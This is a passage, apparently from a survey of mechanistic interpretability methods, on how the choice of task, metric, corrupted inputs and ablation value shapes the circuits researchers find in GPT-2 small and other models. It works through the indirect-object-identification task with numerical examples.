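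The second view seems better for IOI. The sentence makes "Mary" the right answer for any reader. If so, we can't infer anything about the network from the existence of the task, and whether the network has a single capacity corresponding to it is an empirical question. An analytical account can cite two mechanisms, as long as it distinguishes them and explains when each one operates, but it can't average over the examples and present the result as one mechanism.

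We would have better evidence that a task picks out a single capacity if its circuit transferred in both directions to variants that the researcher chose in advance, and did worse on prompts outside the task than on those inside it. The evidence would be stronger still if the task's boundary emerged without anyone specifying it. As a step towards this, Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for each one, without using the task labels, and then looking for a circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses rather than established mechanisms. If a researcher mixed IOI prompts with other sentences about people and the IOI prompts formed their own group, that would be a reason to think that "IOI" describes something about GPT-2 small and not only about the researchers' dataset.

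It also helps to test a single component for the same activity on inputs unrelated to the task. McDougall and colleagues did this for head 10.7 with repeated sequences of random tokens. The head ranks first in GPT-2 small both for suppressing copies on IOI prompts and for lowering the logit of the token that would continue a repeated random sequence. Those sequences contain no givers or recipients, so the head's behavior on IOI prompts is better explained as part of a wider capacity to suppress copying.

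## Choosing the task metric

Once researchers have chosen a capacity, they need a metric for how well the network exercises it. Two researchers can study IOI on the same prompts and still disagree about a head's function because one counts correct answers and the other measures logit differences. The first is explaining the network's capacity to complete the prompt with "Mary", and the second is explaining its slightly different capacity to give "Mary" a much higher logit than "John".

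### What each metric leaves out

*Accuracy* is the share of prompts on which the right answer gets the highest logit. It doesn't depend on the size of the lead, so if "Mary" leads by 3.56, a head that adds 0.5 to that lead doesn't change accuracy. It does depend on which tokens the right answer is compared with, which may be why the figures for GPT-2 small on IOI differ.

*Answer probability* is the probability that the network gives to the right answer $a$. Writing $\ell_t$ for the logit of token $t$,

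$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\ell_a}}{\sum_t e^{\ell_t}}$$

The probability of the correct name depends on every logit in the vocabulary. A component can therefore raise it by telling the two names apart or just by making all the other words less likely, and the probability alone doesn't show which. The probability also has little room to rise when it is already close to 1.

*Logit difference*, $\ell_a - \ell_b$, depends only on the logits of the two names, so it doesn't change when a component raises both equally or when a third word's logit overtakes them. Its main advantage is that the direct effects of the components can be summed, if one holds the rescaling divisor fixed.

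Logit difference works poorly for tasks with several right answers. In the Greater-Than task, for example, if the prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", any number above 41 is right. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out that one can't simply add up the logits of the right answers, because logits are not normalized. They instead use the total probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones.

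*KL divergence* compares the altered network's whole distribution $Q$ with the full network's distribution $P$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The KL divergence from the full network's predictions to the altered network's is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It equals how much the change would raise the average loss if the next tokens were sampled from the full network's predictions. Nobody has to specify a right answer to compute it, but for the same reason it doesn't show whether the change made the network better or worse.

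*Next-token loss* on a single task prompt is $-\ln P(a)$, so ranking changes by it gives the same order as ranking them by answer probability. On ordinary text, the loss is an average over many continuations, and networks that make quite different predictions can have the same average.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has a vocabulary of three tokens: A (the right name), B (the wrong name), and C (some other word). All scores start at 0, and three components change them.

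- X adds 2 to both A and B.
- Y adds 1 to A.
- Z subtracts 0.5 from A.

The final scores are 2.5, 2 and 0. The logit difference is 0.5, and the probability of A is $e^{2.5}/(e^{2.5}+e^{2}+e^{0}) = 12.18/20.57$, or 0.592. The table shows the effect of ablating one component at a time by setting its contribution to zero. The last row gives the mean loss on text where A and B come next equally often.

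| Metric | Full network | Without X | Without Y | Without Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer | A (right) | A (right) | B (wrong) | A (right) |
| Logit difference | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Probability of A | 0.592 | 0.452 | 0.348 | 0.705 |
| KL divergence from the full network | 0 | 0.173 | 0.123 | 0.029 |
| Mean loss on mixed text | 0.774 | 1.044 | 0.805 | 0.849 |

Only Y matters for accuracy. Y and Z both matter for logit difference, in opposite directions, and all three components matter for probability. The ranking also depends on the metric, since ablating Y has the largest effect on logit difference but the smallest on mean loss.

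Z resembles head 10.7, the copy-suppressing head. Removing Z doubles the network's logit difference, so the network does better on the task. But its mean loss on the mixed text rises from 0.774 to 0.849, because it gives A a probability of 0.705 even though A comes next only half the time.

Whether X belongs in the explanation depends on the question. An explanation of how the network selects between the two names can leave X out, but an explanation of why it produces a name at all can't, because X puts both names ahead of C.

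Removing Z changed the probability of A noticeably only because the network was unsure of its answer. If Y added 5 instead of 1, the probability of A would be 0.988, and removing Z would raise it by 0.005 instead of 0.113, but would still change the logit difference by 0.5. Hanna and colleagues avoid the probability difference on tasks with one right answer for a similar reason. They cite earlier reports that this metric can hide components that hurt performance.

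### Finding circuits with different metrics

The metric matters even more when an algorithm uses it to decide what belongs in a circuit. In 2023, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced such an algorithm, called ACDC. It starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it substitutes the value from a corrupted input, and it removes the connection for good if

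$$D(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

Here $G$ is the whole network, $H$ is what remains of it so far, $H_{\text{new}}$ is $H$ without the connection, and $\tau$ is a threshold. The algorithm removes a connection if doing so adds little to the KL divergence. If the metric is logit difference instead, the algorithm keeps a connection only if removing it would lower the logit difference by at least $\tau$.

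Conmy and colleagues compared the results with circuits that other researchers had found by hand for IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. In the Docstring task, a small model predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. A score of 1 means the algorithm ranks every connection in the reference circuit above all the others, and guessing would score about 0.5. They also adapted two older methods, Subnetwork Probing (SP) and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP). The task metric was logit difference for IOI and Docstring and probability difference for Greater-Than.

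| Task | ACDC: KL / task metric | SP: KL / task metric | HISP: KL / task metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 / 0.589 | 0.823 / 0.707 | 0.789 / 0.836 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 / 0.461 | 0.806 / 0.812 | 0.693 / 0.706 |
| Docstring | 0.982 / 0.972 | 0.937 / 0.942 | 0.805 / 0.821 |

KL divergence gave much better results with ACDC on two tasks. Conmy and colleagues concluded that it was the "least flawed" metric they had tried. But HISP did slightly better with the task metric on all three tasks, so the advantage of KL divergence depends on the algorithm.

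ACDC does badly with logit difference partly because it discards whatever lowers the score. In the worked example, it would keep Y and drop X and Z, leaving a network with a logit difference of 1.0, twice the original. Conmy and colleagues saw this on a larger scale. Their runs with this metric never found the Negative Name Movers, and some of the IOI circuits reached logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the whole network on their prompts. Such a circuit performs the task better than GPT-2 small does, so it can't be an accurate account of how GPT-2 small performs it.

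They also considered matching the network's logit difference instead of maximizing it, but found this unstable. A connection that raises the logit difference looks useful when the circuit's value is below the network's and harmful when the circuit's value is above it, so the result depends on the order in which the algorithm tests the connections.

KL divergence has its own weakness. In the worked example, suppose ACDC runs with a threshold of 0.05 and tests Z first. Removing Z raises the divergence to only 0.029, so ACDC removes it. Removing Y as well raises the divergence to only 0.031, so ACDC removes Y too. Only X remains, and it gives A and B equal scores. The divergence is small even though the remaining network can no longer tell the names apart. If ACDC had tested Y first, it would have kept Y, because removing Y alone raises the divergence to 0.123.

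In the IOI experiments, ACDC with KL divergence found the Negative Name Movers only at a very low threshold, where it also included many heads outside Wang and colleagues' circuit. The experiments used 50 prompts from a single template, so they don't establish how the metrics would compare on more varied text.

### Agreement with a known circuit

A circuit can closely match a reference circuit and still fail at the task. For the Docstring task, ACDC found a circuit of 34 connections that closely matched the hand-drawn one, which had 37. The whole model's average logit difference was 0.48, but the two circuits scored −1.7 and −1.6, so on average both gave a wrong variable name a higher logit than the correct one. Conmy and colleagues also warn that hand-drawn circuits probably include some unnecessary connections and miss some important ones.

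Hanna and colleagues tested how overlap relates to faithfulness. They used edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of every connection from gradients instead of patching each one separately. In GPT-2 small, the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the manual IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%, meaning it did no better than the network run on corrupted inputs. The corresponding circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%.

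Leaving out a single connection can make a circuit unfaithful. When Hanna and colleagues looked for a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects, EAP missed the connection from the input to the first MLP block, and its circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 connections.

Overlap is also a poor guide when comparing tasks. Hanna and colleagues measured it as the number of components two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The circuit for naming the country of a capital city and the circuit for naming a category (diamonds are gems) had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. No symmetric measure of overlap could predict both numbers. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap correlated strongly with faithfulness (0.86), but it predicted little for pairs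 with moderate overlap, where a prediction would be most useful.

Low overlap doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on a task of continuing a repeated sequence, using common tokens in some runs and rare ones in others. The circuits had different connections but generally worked on one another's inputs. Their measured accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when the test preserved every outgoing connection of a circuit's components than when it preserved only the connections ACDC had selected.

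### Performing the task and matching the network

Even researchers who measure faithfulness directly can mean two things by it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, observe that some studies ask whether a circuit performs the task well, while others want every component with a strong effect, including the harmful ones. They define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ as

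$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything ablated. They then compute two scores from it:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

$C_k$ is the circuit that a method finds when limited to a share $k$ of the network's connections. A method with a high CPR (circuit performance ratio) finds circuits that perform the task well at many sizes, while one with a low CMD (circuit-model distance) finds circuits whose scores stay close to the full network's. Mueller and colleagues estimate both metrics from ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections.

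CPR and CMD can favor different methods. Suppose two methods build circuits by adding the components X, Y and Z one at a time. We estimate the area for CPR by joining the values of $f$ with straight lines, and the area for CMD by doing the same with the values of $|1-f|$.

| Order in which the method adds components | $f$ with 0, 1, 2 and 3 components | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
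|---|---|---|---|
| Y, X, Z | 0, 2, 2, 1 | 1.50 | 0.83 |
| Y, Z, X | 0, 2, 1, 1 | 1.17 | 0.50 |

The method that adds Z later scores higher on performance, and the one that adds Z early scores higher on matching the network. X has no effect on either score, because both are based on logit difference. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that "the metric defines the task" and that no choice of $m$ is perfect.

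In their own comparison, the same method had the best average on both scores. A method that learns which connections to keep by trying to preserve the network's behavior was competitive on CMD but, as one would expect, less so on CPR. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) still reports the two scores separately.

A good average can also hide failures on individual prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined the finding that the IOI circuit keeps 87% of the network's logit difference. Wang and colleagues had averaged the logit differences before taking the ratio. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives substantially higher figures. For example, if the network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, the ratio of the averages is 89%, while the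 average of the ratios (75% and 200%) is 137.5%.

Averaging across prompts before taking the ratio seems the better choice, because a prompt on which the network has almost no preference can produce an enormous ratio. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. But it also lets overshoots on some prompts cancel shortfalls on others. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between prompts even apart from the outliers, and they recommend checking the worst cases as well as the average. To claim that the circuit explains GPT-2 small's answer to a particular sentence, a researcher needs a score for that sentence.

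### Causal scrubbing and recovered loss

The metrics so far score a circuit, which is a list of parts. Researchers at Redwood Research developed causal scrubbing in 2022 to test more detailed hypotheses that also cover what information the parts carry. The method replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this should make no difference. If the hypothesis is that a part doesn't matter, its activation can come from any input. If the hypothesis is that the S-Inhibition Heads pass on only the position of the repeated name, their outputs can come from any prompt that repeats a name in the same position. Preserved performance after the replacements supports the hypothesis.

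The developers often measured performance as the percentage of loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}\times 100\%$$

$L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the right answers among the outputs. If the model's loss is 3.0, the shuffled loss is 8.0, and the loss after scrubbing is 3.5, the hypothesis recovers 90%.

One critic objected that a hypothesis can recover 100% of the loss even when the scrubbed network computes a different function from the original. Suppose a network has learned to compute $\sin x$, but the researcher tests it on examples where the right answer is always 0. If scrubbing changes the network's output to $\cos x$, the mean squared error over a full cycle stays the same, because $\sin^2 x$ and $\cos^2 x$ have the same average. The critic proposed comparing the scrubbed output with the original output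 on each input.

In the worked example, too, a computation that gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 2.5 has exactly the network's mean loss on the mixed text, 0.774, but gives the wrong name the higher score. Its logit difference is −0.5 instead of 0.5, and its KL divergence from the full network is 0.117.

The developers replied that the researcher should choose a metric that fits the question. To explain why the network approximates $\sin x$, the researcher should measure its distance from $\sin x$. The error on examples whose right answer is 0 measures only how badly the network does on those examples, and $\cos x$ does just as badly. They added that comparing outputs doesn't solve the problem either. If one component computes $\sin x$, a second also computes it and a third subtracts it, a hypothesis that mentions only the first reproduces the output perfectly but misses the other two.

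They also preferred loss because comparing whole outputs forces the researcher to explain noise. Even an untrained network has an output distribution, and a researcher could look for a circuit that reproduces it, although the network isn't doing anything interesting. This matters for the liberality objection because a metric that rewards any match with the network's behavior gives a researcher no reason to think the behavior was worth explaining.

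Conmy and colleagues ran a control of this kind on networks whose weights they had shuffled. All the algorithms reached lower KL divergences on the trained network, so they were detecting something that training had produced. But HISP and SP could also reduce the divergence on the shuffled networks in some settings, which Conmy and colleagues took as a sign that these methods are more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

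The critic is right that recovered loss doesn't establish that a hypothesis describes the network's own computation. The developers' reply shows that matching outputs doesn't establish this either, although it does rule out the $\cos x$ hypothesis. A hypothesis that passes both tests can still omit components that cancel each other out, and a researcher has to ablate those components separately to find them.

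### Which metric suits which claim

Each metric suits a different claim about what a component does. The last column gives the verdicts for X, Y and Z.

| Claim about a component | Suitable metric | Verdict in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| It helps the network choose the right name over the wrong one | Logit difference | Y helps, Z hinders |
| The network needs it to get the answer right | Accuracy | True only of Y |
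| It helps make the right answer likely | Answer probability | X and Y help, Z hinders |
| It helps produce the network's predictions, good or bad | KL divergence | X, Y and Z all contribute |
| It helps the network predict a certain kind of text | Next-token loss on that text | X, Y and Z all help on the mixed text |

These verdicts are compatible, since each concerns a different capacity.

Logit difference is the natural choice for the Name Movers, since Wang and colleagues wanted to explain the preference for one name over the other. The claim should state both the right answer and the wrong one. Accuracy is more relevant for a claim about what users see, because a user who always gets the top answer never sees the margin. But accuracy is bad for finding components, since it misses every effect too small to change the answer.

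For a claim about a whole circuit, the metric can measure either how well the circuit performs the task or how closely it matches the network. A circuit of components that promote the right answer should have a high CPR. A circuit that researchers present as the complete mechanism should have a low CMD, and also a low KL divergence if the claim covers predictions beyond the two names. KL divergence should be used together with logit difference, because X alone comes within 0.031 of the full network on KL divergence but cannot choose between A and B.

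## Choosing the corrupted inputs and the replacement values

A patching experiment explains a difference between a model's outputs on two prompts. If GPT-2 small completes the clean input with "Mary" and the corrupted one with "John", the experiment helps explain why the model wrote "Mary" rather than "John". It can't explain why the model wrote a name rather than some other word, because both completions are names.

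Everyday explanations work this way too. Someone who asks why the train is late may want to know why it is late rather than on time, or why today rather than yesterday. A signal fault that delays the train every morning explains only the first. An explanation of why one thing happened rather than another is called contrastive.

In a network, the contrast determines which components an experiment can detect. Let $c(x)$ be a component's activation on the clean input $x$, let $x'$ be the corrupted input, and let $M(x, c)$ be the network's score on $x$ with the component's activation set to $c$. Patching from the corrupted run into the clean one then measures

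$$\text{effect} = M(x, c(x)) - M(x, c(x'))$$

If the component behaves alike on both prompts, $c(x')$ equals $c(x)$ and the effect is zero, however much the network depends on the component.

### One prompt, three contrasts

Take the clean input "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and suppose three components help to complete it. N signals that a name is due, D signals that some name has occurred twice, and W signals which name that was. A researcher could use any of these corrupted inputs:

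- *Unrelated text:* "The river was so high after the rain that it flooded most of the"
- *Three different names:* "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to"
- *Repeated name swapped:* "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

For example, suppose N adds 4 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John", D switches on a penalty of 3, and W determines which name it applies to. The only other candidate is "the", with a logit of 0. On the clean input, "Mary" has a logit of 4 and "John" has 1, so the probability of "Mary" is 0.936. Each cell below gives a component's signal on the corrupted input, followed by the probability of "Mary" after patching that signal into the clean run.

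| Component (clean signal) | Unrelated text | Three different names | Repeated name swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| N (a name is due) | No: 0.488 | Yes: 0.936 | Yes: 0.936 |
| D (a name occurred twice) | No: 0.495 | No: 0.495 | Yes: 0.936 |
| W (it was "John") | None: 0.495 | None: 0.495 | "Mary": 0.047 |

All three components have a detectable effect when the corrupted input is the unrelated text, D and W when it uses three different names, and only W when it swaps the name. The swapped-name experiment supports the conclusion that N does nothing to decide between "Mary" and "John", but a researcher who ran only that experiment might report that N does nothing at all.

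The metric can also hide N's effect. Like component X in the earlier worked example, N raises both names' logits equally, so the logit difference stays at 3 even when N's signal comes from the unrelated text. To detect this effect, a researcher needs both a corrupted input where the next word is not expected to be a name and a metric that compares names with other words.

The size of W's effect also depends on the contrast. With three different names, patching W removes the information about which name occurred twice, and the logit difference falls from 3 to 0. If the name is swapped instead, the patch supplies false information and the difference falls to −3. Wang and colleagues used a swapped name when they reversed GPT-2 small's preference by patching the S-Inhibition Heads. Their result shows that these heads can change which name the model favors, but the logit difference might fall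 much less in a network that merely lacked the heads' information.

Even W may be ambiguous. In the swapped prompt, the repeated name changes from "John" to "Mary", but its first occurrence also moves from the second name in the sentence to the first. Heimersheim and Nanda list a corruption that separates these two changes by exchanging the names throughout: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The repeated name is now "Mary" but is still the second one mentioned. This corruption will reveal a component that passes on the name, but not one that passes on only its position.

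The same goes for factual prompts. For "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest an Italian version to find where the model represents the language, and "The Louvre is in" to find where it handles the landmark. They patch between a prompt ending in "the city of" and one ending in "the country of" to find the components that determine which fact about the landmark the model recalls. If the two prompts are about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden, patching won't find components that respond to political leaders in general or that expect a country as the answer.

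*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses two contrasts for multiple-choice questions. One kind of corrupted prompt changes the symbol of the correct option, and the other changes its content. A model could choose the right answer in one place and look up its symbol in another, so a researcher who used a single contrast could miss one of these steps.

### Causal tracing

Finding a good second prompt takes work, so some researchers have added noise instead. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues did this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), where they introduced a method called causal tracing to find where a model stores facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower.

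1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and save the activations.
2. Run it again, adding Gaussian noise (random numbers from a normal distribution) to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, the lists of numbers that encode "The Eiffel Tower". The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings, so "Paris" becomes much less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activations in several adjacent layers, and see which layers bring "Paris" back.

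The largest effects came from MLP blocks in the early-middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues took this to be where the model retrieves the fact.

The noisy run has no alternative answer, so it's unclear what "Paris" is being contrasted with. The noise also turns the subject into vectors that don't correspond to any word. Its strength matters too, because according to Heimersheim and Nanda, the model can still recover the right answer if the noise is even slightly weaker than in the original study.

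Zhang and Nanda compared noise with symmetric token replacement, which swaps the key tokens for similar ones. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, they collected 145 pairs of prompts of equal length, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". They restored five MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but this peak was barely noticeable with token replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement, and the discrepancy appeared whether they measured probability or logit difference.

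Restoring several layers together contributed to the peak. Under the original settings, which corrupted the inputs with noise and measured effects by probability, restoring windows of three, five and ten layers gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. So the method partly measured the joint effect of neighboring layers.

Noise does not always exaggerate results. When Zhang and Nanda studied arithmetic in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, token replacement gave peaks up to four times sharper than noise did for addition and subtraction. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. A researcher therefore can't correct a noise-based result by scaling it down.

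### Noise and token replacement on IOI

Zhang and Nanda also tried to rediscover the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They corrupted only the second occurrence of the subject, either by replacing it with the other name (the swapped prompt above) or by adding noise to its embedding. They then restored the clean output of one head at a time in the corrupted run. They counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

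| Corruption | Metric | Heads that seem to help | Heads that seem to hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Swapped name | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Swapped name | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
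| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Every head in the table belongs to Wang and colleagues' circuit, but no combination found more than eight of the circuit's 26 heads. All six combinations missed the Name Movers 9.6 and 10.0.

A different contrast finds those two. Zhang and Nanda kept the last name and replaced the first two with unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to". With logit difference as the metric, patching found all three Name Movers and both Negative Name Movers, but no other heads, not even the S-Inhibition Heads. This is probably because "Mary" no longer occurs in the corrupted prompt. Restoring an S-Inhibition Head can redirect the Name Movers' attention, but there is no "Mary" for them to attend to. Only a head whose output already carries the name can restore it. Neither contrast gives a wrong result, but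 a researcher who used only one would have reported only part of the circuit.

The table also shows that a contrast can limit how far a metric can fall. After the swap, the probability of "Mary" is only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head can lower it by at most 0.03. Restoring head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, which was too little to count as a detection. Under noise, the probability of "Mary" is still 0.13, and the method detects both Negative Name Movers.

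With noise, head 0.10 appears harmful on two of the metrics, which looks like a real error. Wang and colleagues classed it as a Duplicate Token Head, which helps by detecting that "John" has occurred before. Zhang and Nanda found that the head's usual attention from the second "John" to the first largely disappears in the noisy run. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embedding directly.

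The damage also extends to later heads. On clean prompts, the Name Movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. After the swap they keep the same pattern with the names' roles exchanged, but under noise they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads recovered the full logit difference after the swap but only 49% of it under noise. So the noise removed the information about which name occurred twice and also disrupted the heads that would have used it. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement whenever a matching prompt is available.

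On the Greater-Than task, noise and token replacement identified mostly different heads. But in the small model that completes Python documentation, all six combinations identified heads 3.0 and 3.6, which move the variable name to the output. This agreement is stronger evidence for the heads' role than a large effect from any single combination would be.

### What to put in a component's place

Ablation doesn't need a second prompt for each clean one, but the researcher still has to choose a replacement for the component's activation. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) compare the usual options with one of their own.

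- *Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero.
- *Mean ablation* sets it to its average over some set of inputs.
- *Resample ablation* sets it to its value on another input, drawn at random. (Many researchers also use the term for patching from a paired corrupted input, which Li and Janson call counterfactual ablation.)
- *Optimal ablation*, their proposal, sets it to whichever constant does the least damage on average:

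$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}(X, a)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(X,a)$ is the loss on input $X$ when the component's activation is $a$. Li and Janson measure this loss against the intact network's predictions.

"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" argues that replacing a component's value can hurt the network in two ways. The replacement can delete information the network needed, or it can insert misleading information, which the paper calls spoofing. Only the harm from deletion measures how important the component's information was.

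Suppose a head writes 5 when "John" is the repeated name and 7 when "Mary" is. A later part of the network subtracts this number from 6, multiplies the result by 3, and adds it to the lead of "Mary" over "John". The right name therefore always leads by 3. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common and the names are the only candidates, the replacements have these effects:

| Replacement | Value | Average lead of the right name | Average loss |
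|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 or 7, as appropriate | 3 | 0.05 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 9.00 |
| Mean | 6 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Resample | 5 or 7 at random | 0 | 1.55 |
| Optimal | 6 | 0 | 0.69 |

All the replacements delete the same information, but zero ablation raises the loss about 14 times as much as mean ablation. The later part responds to a zero as if it were an extremely strong signal that "John" occurred twice. Average logit difference doesn't reveal this because the errors on half of the prompts cancel the overshoots on the other half.

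Spoofing seems to be common. When Li and Janson ablated the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, the median component's effect under optimal ablation was 33% of its effect under mean ablation, 18% of its effect under resample ablation and 11% of its effect under zero ablation. The ranking of the components also changed. Its correlation with the ranking from paired corrupted prompts was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

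They also repeated causal tracing with an optimized constant in place of the noisy subject. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 of GPT-2 XL at the final token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, no window of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2%. For windows centered on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant. So the noise had made relevant layers look less important and irrelevant layers look more important.

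Optimal ablation still doesn't settle which components matter, because it measures only what varies over the chosen inputs. On IOI prompts, N always signals that a name is due. The best constant for N is that same signal, so ablating N does no damage. Mean ablation over IOI prompts has the same limitation, since the means preserve what N and D contribute. Wang and colleagues took their means over prompts with three different names, which preserves N's signal but removes D's. Zero ablation has its faults, but it removes both signals.

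Miller and colleagues found a clear case where the choice of replacement value matters, in a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program, so its workings are known exactly. At each position, the transformer outputs the share of the characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input, so resampling leaves that information intact while zeroing destroys it. In their study of ACDC, Conmy and colleagues had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit, so their algorithms, which resample, seemed to fail when they left it out. Once Miller and colleagues dropped such connections from the reference circuit and applied all the algorithms to connections instead of whole components, each algorithm recovered the circuit perfectly.

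On this view, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the components that determine that the next token should be a name, and mean ablation suits one who takes that as given. But *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation requires more components in the circuit, and suggests that zeroing an irrelevant component can disrupt relevant ones later in the model. Some of the extra components may therefore be included only because they limit the damage from the zeros.

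### Activations the network never produces

In the example above, the head never writes the mean value of 6. That did no harm, because the later part does simple arithmetic. If that part treated values near 6 differently, mean ablation would have triggered behavior that never occurs in normal use.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that patching can easily produce unnatural activations. Suppose a layer's natural activations are pairs of numbers that lie on or within a circle of radius $r$ around zero, including $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$. Replacing the first coordinate of $(0, r)$ with that of $(r, 0)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, at a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,r \approx 1.41r$ from the center. They also tested three methods that researchers use on real language models, and each produced activations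 that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other.

Some of these differences are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others activate pathways that natural inputs never use. Such a pathway may produce the behavior that the researcher predicted, so the experiment seems to confirm a mechanism that the network doesn't ordinarily have. Whether a difference is harmful depends on the claim being tested. A difference that cancels out before the output doesn't affect a claim about the output, but it may invalidate a claim about an intermediate layer. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason, so a test for harmful differences can't be checked against known answers.

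Natural corrupted prompts reduce the problem but don't remove it. When W's signal comes from the swapped prompt, later layers receive the information that "Mary" occurred twice, while the other activations come from a sentence where "John" occurred twice. Each activation is normal by itself, but the combination may never occur when the model runs normally.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges that mean ablation can take a model outside its normal range and remove variation the model depends on. It still uses mean ablation because it found that the method gives much more complete circuits than activation patching. This is expected if patching between matched prompts hides whatever the prompts have in common.

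### How far the IOI circuit's score moves

Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for the IOI circuit depends on how they removed everything outside it. They ablated whole heads by replacing their outputs with averages over about seven prompts per template, and kept each circuit head only at the token positions where they thought it performed its function. Miller and colleagues varied these choices.

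| Change in procedure | Effect on the share of the logit difference that the circuit keeps |
|---|---|
| Ablating every connection outside the circuit, instead of every head outside it | Substantially higher |
| Resampling from prompts with three different names, instead of averaging over them | Lower (statistically significant for heads but not for connections) |
| Ignoring token positions | Lower |
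| Averaging over more prompts | Higher with each increase |

The first change matters because Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections. If only whole heads are ablated, the circuit's heads can still exchange information along connections that aren't in the diagram. The test that best matches the hypothesis therefore removes connections and takes token positions into account. Its median score was well over 100%, which means that on at least half of the prompts the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than GPT-2 small's does.

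Miller and colleagues say that figures above 100% or below zero would have given Wang and colleagues much less confidence in the circuit, and might have led them to include different connections. They compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They conclude that the task "cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". That fits the example of N, because whether N counts as part of the task depends on what the researcher wants to explain. But it doesn't justify every change in the score. If the score keeps rising as more prompts are averaged, the average was too rough, whatever the researcher wants to explain.

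Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how the replacement value affects the circuits an algorithm finds. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they ran the same algorithm on the Greater-Than task with mean replacement and with patching from corrupted prompts. The circuits had 28 and 16 connections and an overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either) of 0.571. Since 16/28 is 0.571, the smaller circuit must lie entirely within the larger one. The circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts. For subject-verb agreement, the circuits had 24 and 25 connections and an overlap of 0.96.

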